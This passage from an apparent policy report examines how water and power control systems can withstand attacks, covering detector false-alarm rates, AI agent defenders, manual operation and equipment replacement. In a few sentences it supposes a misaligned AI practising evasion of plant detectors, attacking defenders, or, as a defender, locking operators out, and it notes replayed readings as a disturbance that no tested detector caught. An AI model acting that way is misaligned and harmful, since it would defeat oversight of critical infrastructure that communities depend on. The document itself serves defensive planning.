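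Even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A detector that checks a waterworks every 30 seconds runs 2,880 checks a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of checks during normal operation, staff get about three false alarms a day, and at 1% they get about 29. Suppose the waterworks suffers one attack a year and the detector always catches it. At the 0.1% rate, staff would see about 1,050 false alarms for each real one. A contractor watching 100 such waterworks would have to check about 2,000 false alarms a week to find about two real attacks.

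Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, held 11 detectors to that 0.1% rate. Blakely took normal recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test facility, altered them to imitate attacks, and measured how many of the altered moments each detector flagged. The table gives the best result from the traditional statistical detectors and from the neural networks:

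| Imitated attack | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Extra noise in readings | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Artificial swings in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

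On the real plant's data, at least one statistical detector flagged every altered moment for seven of the nine kinds of attack, while no neural network flagged more than 12% for any kind. A detector can be useful even if it misses most of these moments, since flagging 12% of an hour-long attack gives about 14 warnings. But success on a simulator is poor evidence that a detector will work in a plant.

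None of the detectors flagged replayed readings, which look normal because they were recorded during normal operation. Blakely's imitated attacks were also easier to detect than some real ones would be, because they were not designed to evade a particular detector. A misaligned AI with access to the detector could practise evading it.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as normal operation. In *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), Kus, Wolsing and colleagues tested whether three such detectors could recognise unfamiliar attacks. They used recordings of a small gas pipeline system that included 35 types of attack in seven categories, and left each category out of the training data in turn.

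One detector caught 97.8% of malicious commands that changed the controller's parameters when it had trained on such attacks, but only 2.2% when it had not. Two of the three detectors still caught nearly all attacks in another category without having trained on it. The detection rate for false sensor readings fell less, probably because the detectors had trained on a similar category. Individual false readings within the normal range were much harder to catch than absurd ones.

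Kus and colleagues concluded that these detectors had mostly memorised known attacks. Their results don't apply directly to detectors trained only on normal operation, such as Blakely's. But the results suggest that a score above 99% on familiar attacks is weak evidence that a detector would catch a new one, which an AI with time to experiment might try.

### Language models as defenders

Language models might do better because they can combine clues from many sources. Xu, Wen and colleagues (*L2M-AID*, 2025) built a team of AI agents that detected 97.2% of attacks in the SWaT recordings and wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal activity. At one decision every 30 seconds, that would still be about 26 false alarms a day. The agents also took less than half a minute on average to choose a response, such as isolating a controller. But recorded data doesn't change in response to the agents' actions,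 so the test can't show whether isolating the controller would have kept a real plant stable.

*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet et al., 2026) went further by testing a defender on two live networks with real industrial control systems. Given raw security logs, even the best language model tested was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, and only 3.8% of its findings were correct. *BlueSTAR* therefore used ordinary software to condense the logs into a short list of suspicious signs. Fixed rules then dealt with familiar attacks, and the language model handled the rest.

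The combination worked much better. In one attack whose signs were too ambiguous for fixed rules, the rules alone protected none of the five assets, while the full system protected all five. However, Boboila and colleagues tested only seven attack sequences. They also excluded attackers who adapt to the defender's behaviour or attack the defender itself, both of which a capable misaligned AI might do.

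These tests show progress outside simulation, but not yet in a working plant. A misaligned defender that can isolate machines could also lock operators out of their equipment.

Speed is the best reason to accept some of that risk. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes for an intruder to move from the first computer to a second. The attackers in Poland spent a week exploring before they stopped the turbine, so a human defender would have had time to act. The July 2026 attackers on the water systems only had to change a few settings on exposed controllers, so even a prompt alarm might have come too late to prevent the lockout.

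### Running the plant by hand

In December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also corrupted the firmware in the converters that linked substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, staff were still operating some of the breakers by hand.

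An attack on the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro caused a longer disruption. Ransomware spread through the company's computers in March 2019, and its 35,000 employees had to work without them. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups. Some plants switched to manual operation, in a few cases with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. Production of finished aluminium parts still fell sharply, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

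In the July 2026 water attacks, too, the harm depended partly on whether staff could take over by hand. A record of how long each utility ran manually, and with how many people, would be more useful than a survey of what owners expect.

Those expectations vary with seniority. Zorz reports that every security chief who answered the SANS question expected their plant to keep running if its office network were completely compromised, and that 62% planned to rely temporarily on manual controls. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they were partly capable of this, and 40% didn't know.

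Practising recovery seems to help. Of the organisations that test their recovery plans every year and fully include OT in them, 46% expected to restart their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are predictions, and well-run organisations are probably more likely to hold tests. Even in the group that tests every year, only 58% of OT exercises required plant managers and operators to take part, so many plants are rehearsing without the people who would have to run them by hand.

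### Physical limits, safety systems and spares

Manual operation takes time to start, and some processes become dangerous within seconds. Mechanical protection works without staff or software. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. The town's water tank can have two protections that no network message can change: an overflow pipe that carries away excess water, and a float switch, wired directly to the pump, that stops it when the tank is full.

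Plants with greater hazards also have safety instrumented systems that can shut them down. These are computers too, so they help only if an attacker can't reach them. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network. A physical key could have blocked changes to the controllers' programs, but it was in the wrong position. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led to the attack's discovery.

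That shutdown prevented a possible disaster but still stopped production. Safety systems therefore do little against an attacker who only wants to interrupt supply, and who might even trigger them deliberately. PLCBench left out safety systems, so it can't show how often they would stop an AI.

Spare equipment shortens the interruption. A waterworks could keep a second controller, already programmed, and a copy of the program on an offline drive. This is especially valuable for discontinued models. But an identical spare has the same flaws, so the owner has to block the attacker's route before connecting it.

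### Cyber-informed engineering

Engineers can design a plant so that even an attacker who controls every computer can do only limited harm. Idaho National Laboratory developed this approach, called cyber-informed engineering, and the US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Engineers start with the consequences they most want to prevent, work out how an attacker could cause each one, and look for a physical or procedural change that would make that consequence impossible.

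For example, an attacker might order a waterworks' dosing pump to add too much chlorine. The usual response would be to protect the pump's controller. A cyber-informed design might instead use a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose, or a supply tank that holds too little chlorine to poison the town. Even if the controller stayed exploitable, an attacker couldn't use it to cause that particular harm.

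The reasoning is strong, especially for unpatchable equipment, because in 20 years a small pump will still limit the damage an attack can do, however capable AI becomes. The evidence that the method reduces harm in practice is weaker and comes mostly from case studies and pilot projects. The method is also harder to apply to an old plant than to a new one, because changing a pump may mean changing the pipes around it. It can't remove every danger, since a pump too small to do harm may also be too small for an emergency.

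### When the crews run out

Manual operation depends on people who know the plant, and many of them are close to retirement. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk. Automation adds to the problem because younger operators get less practice at running equipment by hand. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations are using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages. That may help with monitoring, but manual operation still needs people who can go to a pumping station and open a valve.

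Owners also depend on outside companies, and 58% expected to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. An attack that disabled airport software from Collins Aerospace in 2025 caused weeks of flight delays and cancellations. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* cites the attack as a reason to have manual alternatives to systems that other companies run.

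An attack on many sites at once could exhaust the crews even if every worker knew what to do. The July attack on Plymouth, Minnesota, affected 14 sewage pumping stations. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 14 stations would need about 59 people. If one person could look after four stations by driving between them, the city would need about 15 people. The city might manage that for a few days with overtime, but not for months, and neighbouring towns under the same attack would have no staff to lend.

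An AI attacker could make the shortage worse by waiting for a storm or a holiday, or by attacking again as soon as the crews went home.

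## How fast can old equipment be replaced?

Isolation, monitoring and manual operation all leave an unpatchable device in place. Replacing it removes the flaw, unless the new device has the same one. Past programmes suggest that large-scale replacement takes five years or more, even with public money, and that the last few devices are the hardest to remove.

| Programme | Trigger | Who pays | Time | What was left |
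|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Windows versions in the English health service | WannaCry attack, 2017 | Health department, through a central deal for Windows 10 | About six years | 0.58% of monitored devices in June 2023 |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks | National security law, 2020 | Federal government | More than six years so far | 73 of 126 projects in June 2026 |
| End-of-train radios | Public warnings about a flaw first reported in 2005 | Railways | Five to seven years from 2026, by one estimate | No public count |
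| Unsupported edge devices in US agencies | Attacks by foreign states | Each agency | 18 months allowed, from February 2026 | No public count |

### Windows in the English health service

Microsoft announced that the British health department had agreed a deal in 2018, the year after WannaCry, to let every NHS organisation use Windows 10. Progress was slow at first, and in mid-2019 about 1.05 million of the NHS's 1.37 million PCs still ran Windows 7, according to PublicTechnology's *Three quarters of NHS computers still running Windows 7*.

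Microsoft's normal support for Windows 7 ended in January 2020, but its deal covering the NHS included another year of security patches, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The NHS needed that extra year, and Spadafora's *One in three NHS computers still running Windows 7* describes how much of the move off Windows 7 remained during it.

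By June 2023, about 0.58% of the devices that the NHS's security centre could monitor ran Windows XP or Windows 7, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2023). The centre monitored more than 2 million devices, so roughly 12,000 still ran one of the two systems.

In 2019 the NHS still had 2,300 machines running Windows XP, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS still has thousands of PCs running Windows XP*. A minister said it was impossible to set a date for removing them all, because some medical devices had Windows XP built in (Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2019)). The 0.58% leaves out any equipment that the security centre could not monitor.

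The NHS gained little time, because Windows 10 itself lost normal support in October 2025, just over two years after the 2023 count.

Even a serious attack does not guarantee that old equipment will be replaced quickly. Ransomware crippled Ireland's public health service, the HSE, in May 2021. Eleven months later, HSE (2022) reported that 16,569 user devices and 1,047 servers still ran versions of Windows past their end of life. It had negotiated extended support for the most critical of these machines.

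### Huawei and ZTE equipment

A US law of March 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse smaller phone and internet companies for removing equipment that threatened national security, mainly equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The government wanted this equipment removed because it distrusted the makers, which no patch could fix. The equipment was not necessarily old or unpatchable.

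Congress first provided $1.9 billion, which covered 38% of the companies' $4.98 billion in approved costs. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the other $3.08 billion, and the FCC did so in March 2025, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the companies then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

Companies had certified 53 of 126 Rip and Replace projects as complete by June 2026, up from 13 in the December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The jump suggests the funding gap had been the main obstacle, but the approaching deadline may also have prompted companies to file paperwork for work they had already done.

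Companies still had problems after the programme was fully funded. In the latest status updates, 35% of them reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, and 11% had problems with permits or access to sites. The FCC gave 26 companies more time in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported in September that the FCC had recently granted further extensions. A rush to replace industrial controllers would probably run into similar shortages, since few engineers know any particular plant.

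Someone also has to check what happens to the old equipment. One provider could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Equipment that isn't destroyed may end up in another network, as old hospital devices do when their owners resell them.

### Train radios

The railways have no public budget for replacing the radios that can apply a freight train's rear brakes. Neil Smith, one of the researchers who found the flaw, estimates that replacing them could take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion, according to CyberInsider. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, gives his estimate as more than five years and more than $7 billion.

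The $7 billion cost estimate looks high. Ondas Networks, which developed the new radio technology, expects about 70,000 systems to need an upgrade, according to GuruFocus' *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (2025). That works out to $100,000 per system. Installation and time out of service could account for part of that, but no one can check until the railways publish their own costs.

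The Association of American Railroads told Railway Age in July 2025 that railways were working on next-generation devices. Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* reproduces the statement, which contains no date or budget. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Smith says the association had earlier declined to act because the existing devices were at the "end of life". That is a good reason to leave them unrepaired only if replacements are coming soon.

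### Unsupported edge devices in US agencies

On 5 February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to get rid of edge devices that had passed the end of support. These are devices at the boundary of a network, such as routers and firewalls. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* describes the deadlines:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
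|---|---|
| Immediately | Install supported software on any device that can run it |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a process for finding and removing devices before support ends |

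CISA has not made its list public, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Agencies have to pay for the replacements themselves. The order exempts OT, so an agency that runs a dam must replace an unsupported office firewall but can keep an unsupported controller on the gates. The order doesn't apply to private companies or local utilities, although CISA encourages them to follow it.

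CISA promised to monitor compliance, according to HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*, but no compliance data is public yet. Agencies did badly on two similar tasks. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed a June 2025 deadline for securing their cloud services, and 78 had still not complied by February 2026. The inspector general who investigated concluded that CISA lacks the power to enforce its orders.

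Agencies have also struggled to list their equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 22 agencies two years after their deadline to inventory their connected devices, including OT. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that 15 had an inventory and only seven met all the requirements.

Both results may make agencies look less secure than they are, because an agency that missed a single requirement counted as a failure. But an agency that doesn't know which devices it has cannot reliably remove the unsupported ones, so some agencies will probably miss the 2027 deadlines.

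### Costs and small owners

Published budgets rarely separate control equipment from everything else. The EPA estimated in 2023 that U.S. drinking water systems needed $625 billion in investment over 20 years, about two-thirds of it for pipes. Replacing controllers that still work competes for money with repairing pipes that already leak. Federal auditors reported in 2024 that water utilities put clean-water rules first because they are mandatory, while most cybersecurity improvements are voluntary.

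In 2021, Congress set aside $250 million over five years to help rural and municipal electric utilities with cybersecurity. Split equally among the roughly 2,900 such utilities, that is about $17,000 a year each. In 2018, the British government pledged £150 million over three years for NHS cybersecurity, or about £110 for every PC the NHS had. Both budgets are clearly too small to replace most of the equipment, though neither is an estimate of what replacement would cost.

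Small utilities pay more per customer for the same job. Suppose an engineering firm charges $60,000 to replace a pump controller, rewrite its program and test it. That comes to $60 per household in a town of 1,000 households, but 60 cents per household in a city of 100,000 households. The city can also spread the work over several years and keep an engineer on staff, whereas the town has to hire a contractor.

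Small owners are also losing some free help. CISA is ending six free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of concerns about its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). Larger companies can buy an assessment elsewhere.

### The withdrawn water rule

In March 2023, the EPA tried to make cybersecurity part of the regular inspections of American water systems. Its memorandum told states to examine the security of operational technology during sanitary surveys, which most community water systems undergo every three years. If inspectors found a significant weakness, the state would have to make the utility correct it.

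Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two national water associations joined them. They argued that the EPA was imposing a new rule without the public consultation the law requires, that it had exceeded its authority, and that small systems would struggle with the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The court never decided whether the EPA had the authority.

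The opponents reasonably objected that inspectors knew more about wells and treatment than about computer networks. The memorandum also provided no money for new controllers. But an inspector does not need much training to ask whether a controller is on the internet and has a password. Most community systems would have had at least one such inspection before the attacks of July 2026. The EPA could have tried again through the full rule-making process, which is slower but harder to challenge on procedural grounds.

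### Laws on new products

Governments have found it easier to regulate new products than to replace old ones.

| Law | What makers must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products securely and fix flaws throughout a declared support period | Most products sold before 11 December 2027; medical devices and cars, which have their own rules |
| US law on medical devices | Plan for finding and fixing flaws, provide patches and list the software in the device | Devices submitted for approval before 29 March 2023, unless a later change needs a new submission |
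| UK law on connected consumer products | Avoid shared default passwords, accept reports of flaws and state how long updates will last | Industrial controllers and medical devices |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of the three and covers industrial controllers. As adopted in 2024, it required makers to begin reporting actively exploited flaws on 11 September 2026, including flaws in products they had already sold. The other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A product sold before then is exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies it.

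The cut-off applies to each unit rather than each model, so if a controller designed in 2015 is still on sale in 2028, new units will have to meet the requirements. Spare parts built to the same specification as the parts they replace are exempt. This exemption lets owners keep old plants running, but it also lets them replace a broken insecure part with another insecure one.

Makers must support a product for at least five years, or less if its expected life is shorter. They must also consider how long customers will use the product, so a controller built to last 25 years should get much more than five. If makers treated five years as enough, such a controller would spend 80% of its life without support. Regulators will therefore strongly influence whether the law prevents another generation of unsupported equipment.

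Neither the American nor the British law sets a minimum number of years for which makers must support their products. The British law relies on customers to compare the support periods that makers announce. This may work for consumer products such as doorbells, but it does nothing for the equipment in waterworks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, covers operators of essential services and their suppliers but does not address how long makers must support their products.

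In January 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew a policy under which agencies collected a standard security declaration from software suppliers. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) lets each agency set its own requirements and asks agencies to consider insecure hardware, which the old policy neglected. An agency with expert staff could now ask for more than before, but suppliers no longer have to meet one common requirement from the US government, a very large customer.

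### Is replacement worth the money?

New equipment can bring new flaws, especially through built-in web servers and cloud connections. Installing a new controller also leaves the main weakness in place if the owner keeps using a protocol without authentication.

This is a reason to buy carefully rather than keep the old equipment. A useful replacement would check who is sending commands, have a long support period, and let the owner switch off network features the plant doesn't need. Sometimes the best replacement is simpler than the original. If a pump only has to keep a tank full, a float switch could control it without any software.

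The stronger objection is that the same money could prevent more harm elsewhere. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute plan to spend an average of $20,000 on each utility they help. At that rate, the $4.98 billion for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment would help 249,000 utilities, about five times the number of community water systems in the United States. The comparison is unfair to the FCC's programme, because a firewall does not solve the problem of equipment from a manufacturer the FCC distrusts. But the difference in cost is a good reason to take controllers off the internet before replacing them.

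Replacement makes more sense over a longer period, because the owner must keep paying for gateways, filters and monitoring as long as the flawed device stays in service.

### Which devices should go first?

Replacing the oldest devices first is easy to plan because the owner knows when each device was installed and can budget years ahead. It also avoids some breakdowns. Ranked replacement instead starts with the devices whose compromise would cause the most harm, taking into account how easily an attacker could reach them.

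Suppose an owner has 1,000 unpatchable controllers and can replace 40 a year. An attacker could reach 50 of the controllers and do serious harm through them, and these 50 are spread evenly across controllers of all ages.

| Method | Time to replace all 50 | Average wait for each of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 25 years | 12.5 years |
| Ranked, with half the choices wrong | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
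| Ranked, with every choice right | 1.25 years | About 7 months |

In this example, even a poor ranking does far better than replacing the oldest controllers first. The advantage would shrink if the most dangerous controllers were also the oldest, because both methods would then choose many of the same devices. It would disappear if the owner could not tell which controllers mattered, and GAO's findings suggest that many owners lack even a complete list.

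The evidence for ranking is mostly this kind of arithmetic, since no replacement programme has compared the two methods. US policy is moving towards ranking, at least for patches. A CISA order of June 2026 bases deadlines for fixing flaws on risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies are to plan first for the most devastating attacks.

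The order on edge devices combines the two methods. It covers a type of device that attackers can easily reach, and requires agencies to remove those that have reached the end of support. Agencies don't have to estimate the harm from each device, so the approach is practical for owners with few experts.

The FCC's programme ranked companies by size instead. Those with two million customers or fewer came first and eventually received all their approved costs. The programme initially refused Level 3, a large network operator, for lack of money and later paid it about 30%. This order helped the companies least able to pay, but they did not necessarily have the equipment whose failure would do the most harm.

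Ranking each device separately can also be a mistake. One village's pump controller would come near the bottom of any national list, yet the July 2026 attacks disrupted many small waterworks within days. Where hundreds of towns have the same controller and the same contractor, a national programme should rank those controllers as a group. It could then replace some controllers in each area first, so that the same attack would not disable the pumps in every neighbouring town.
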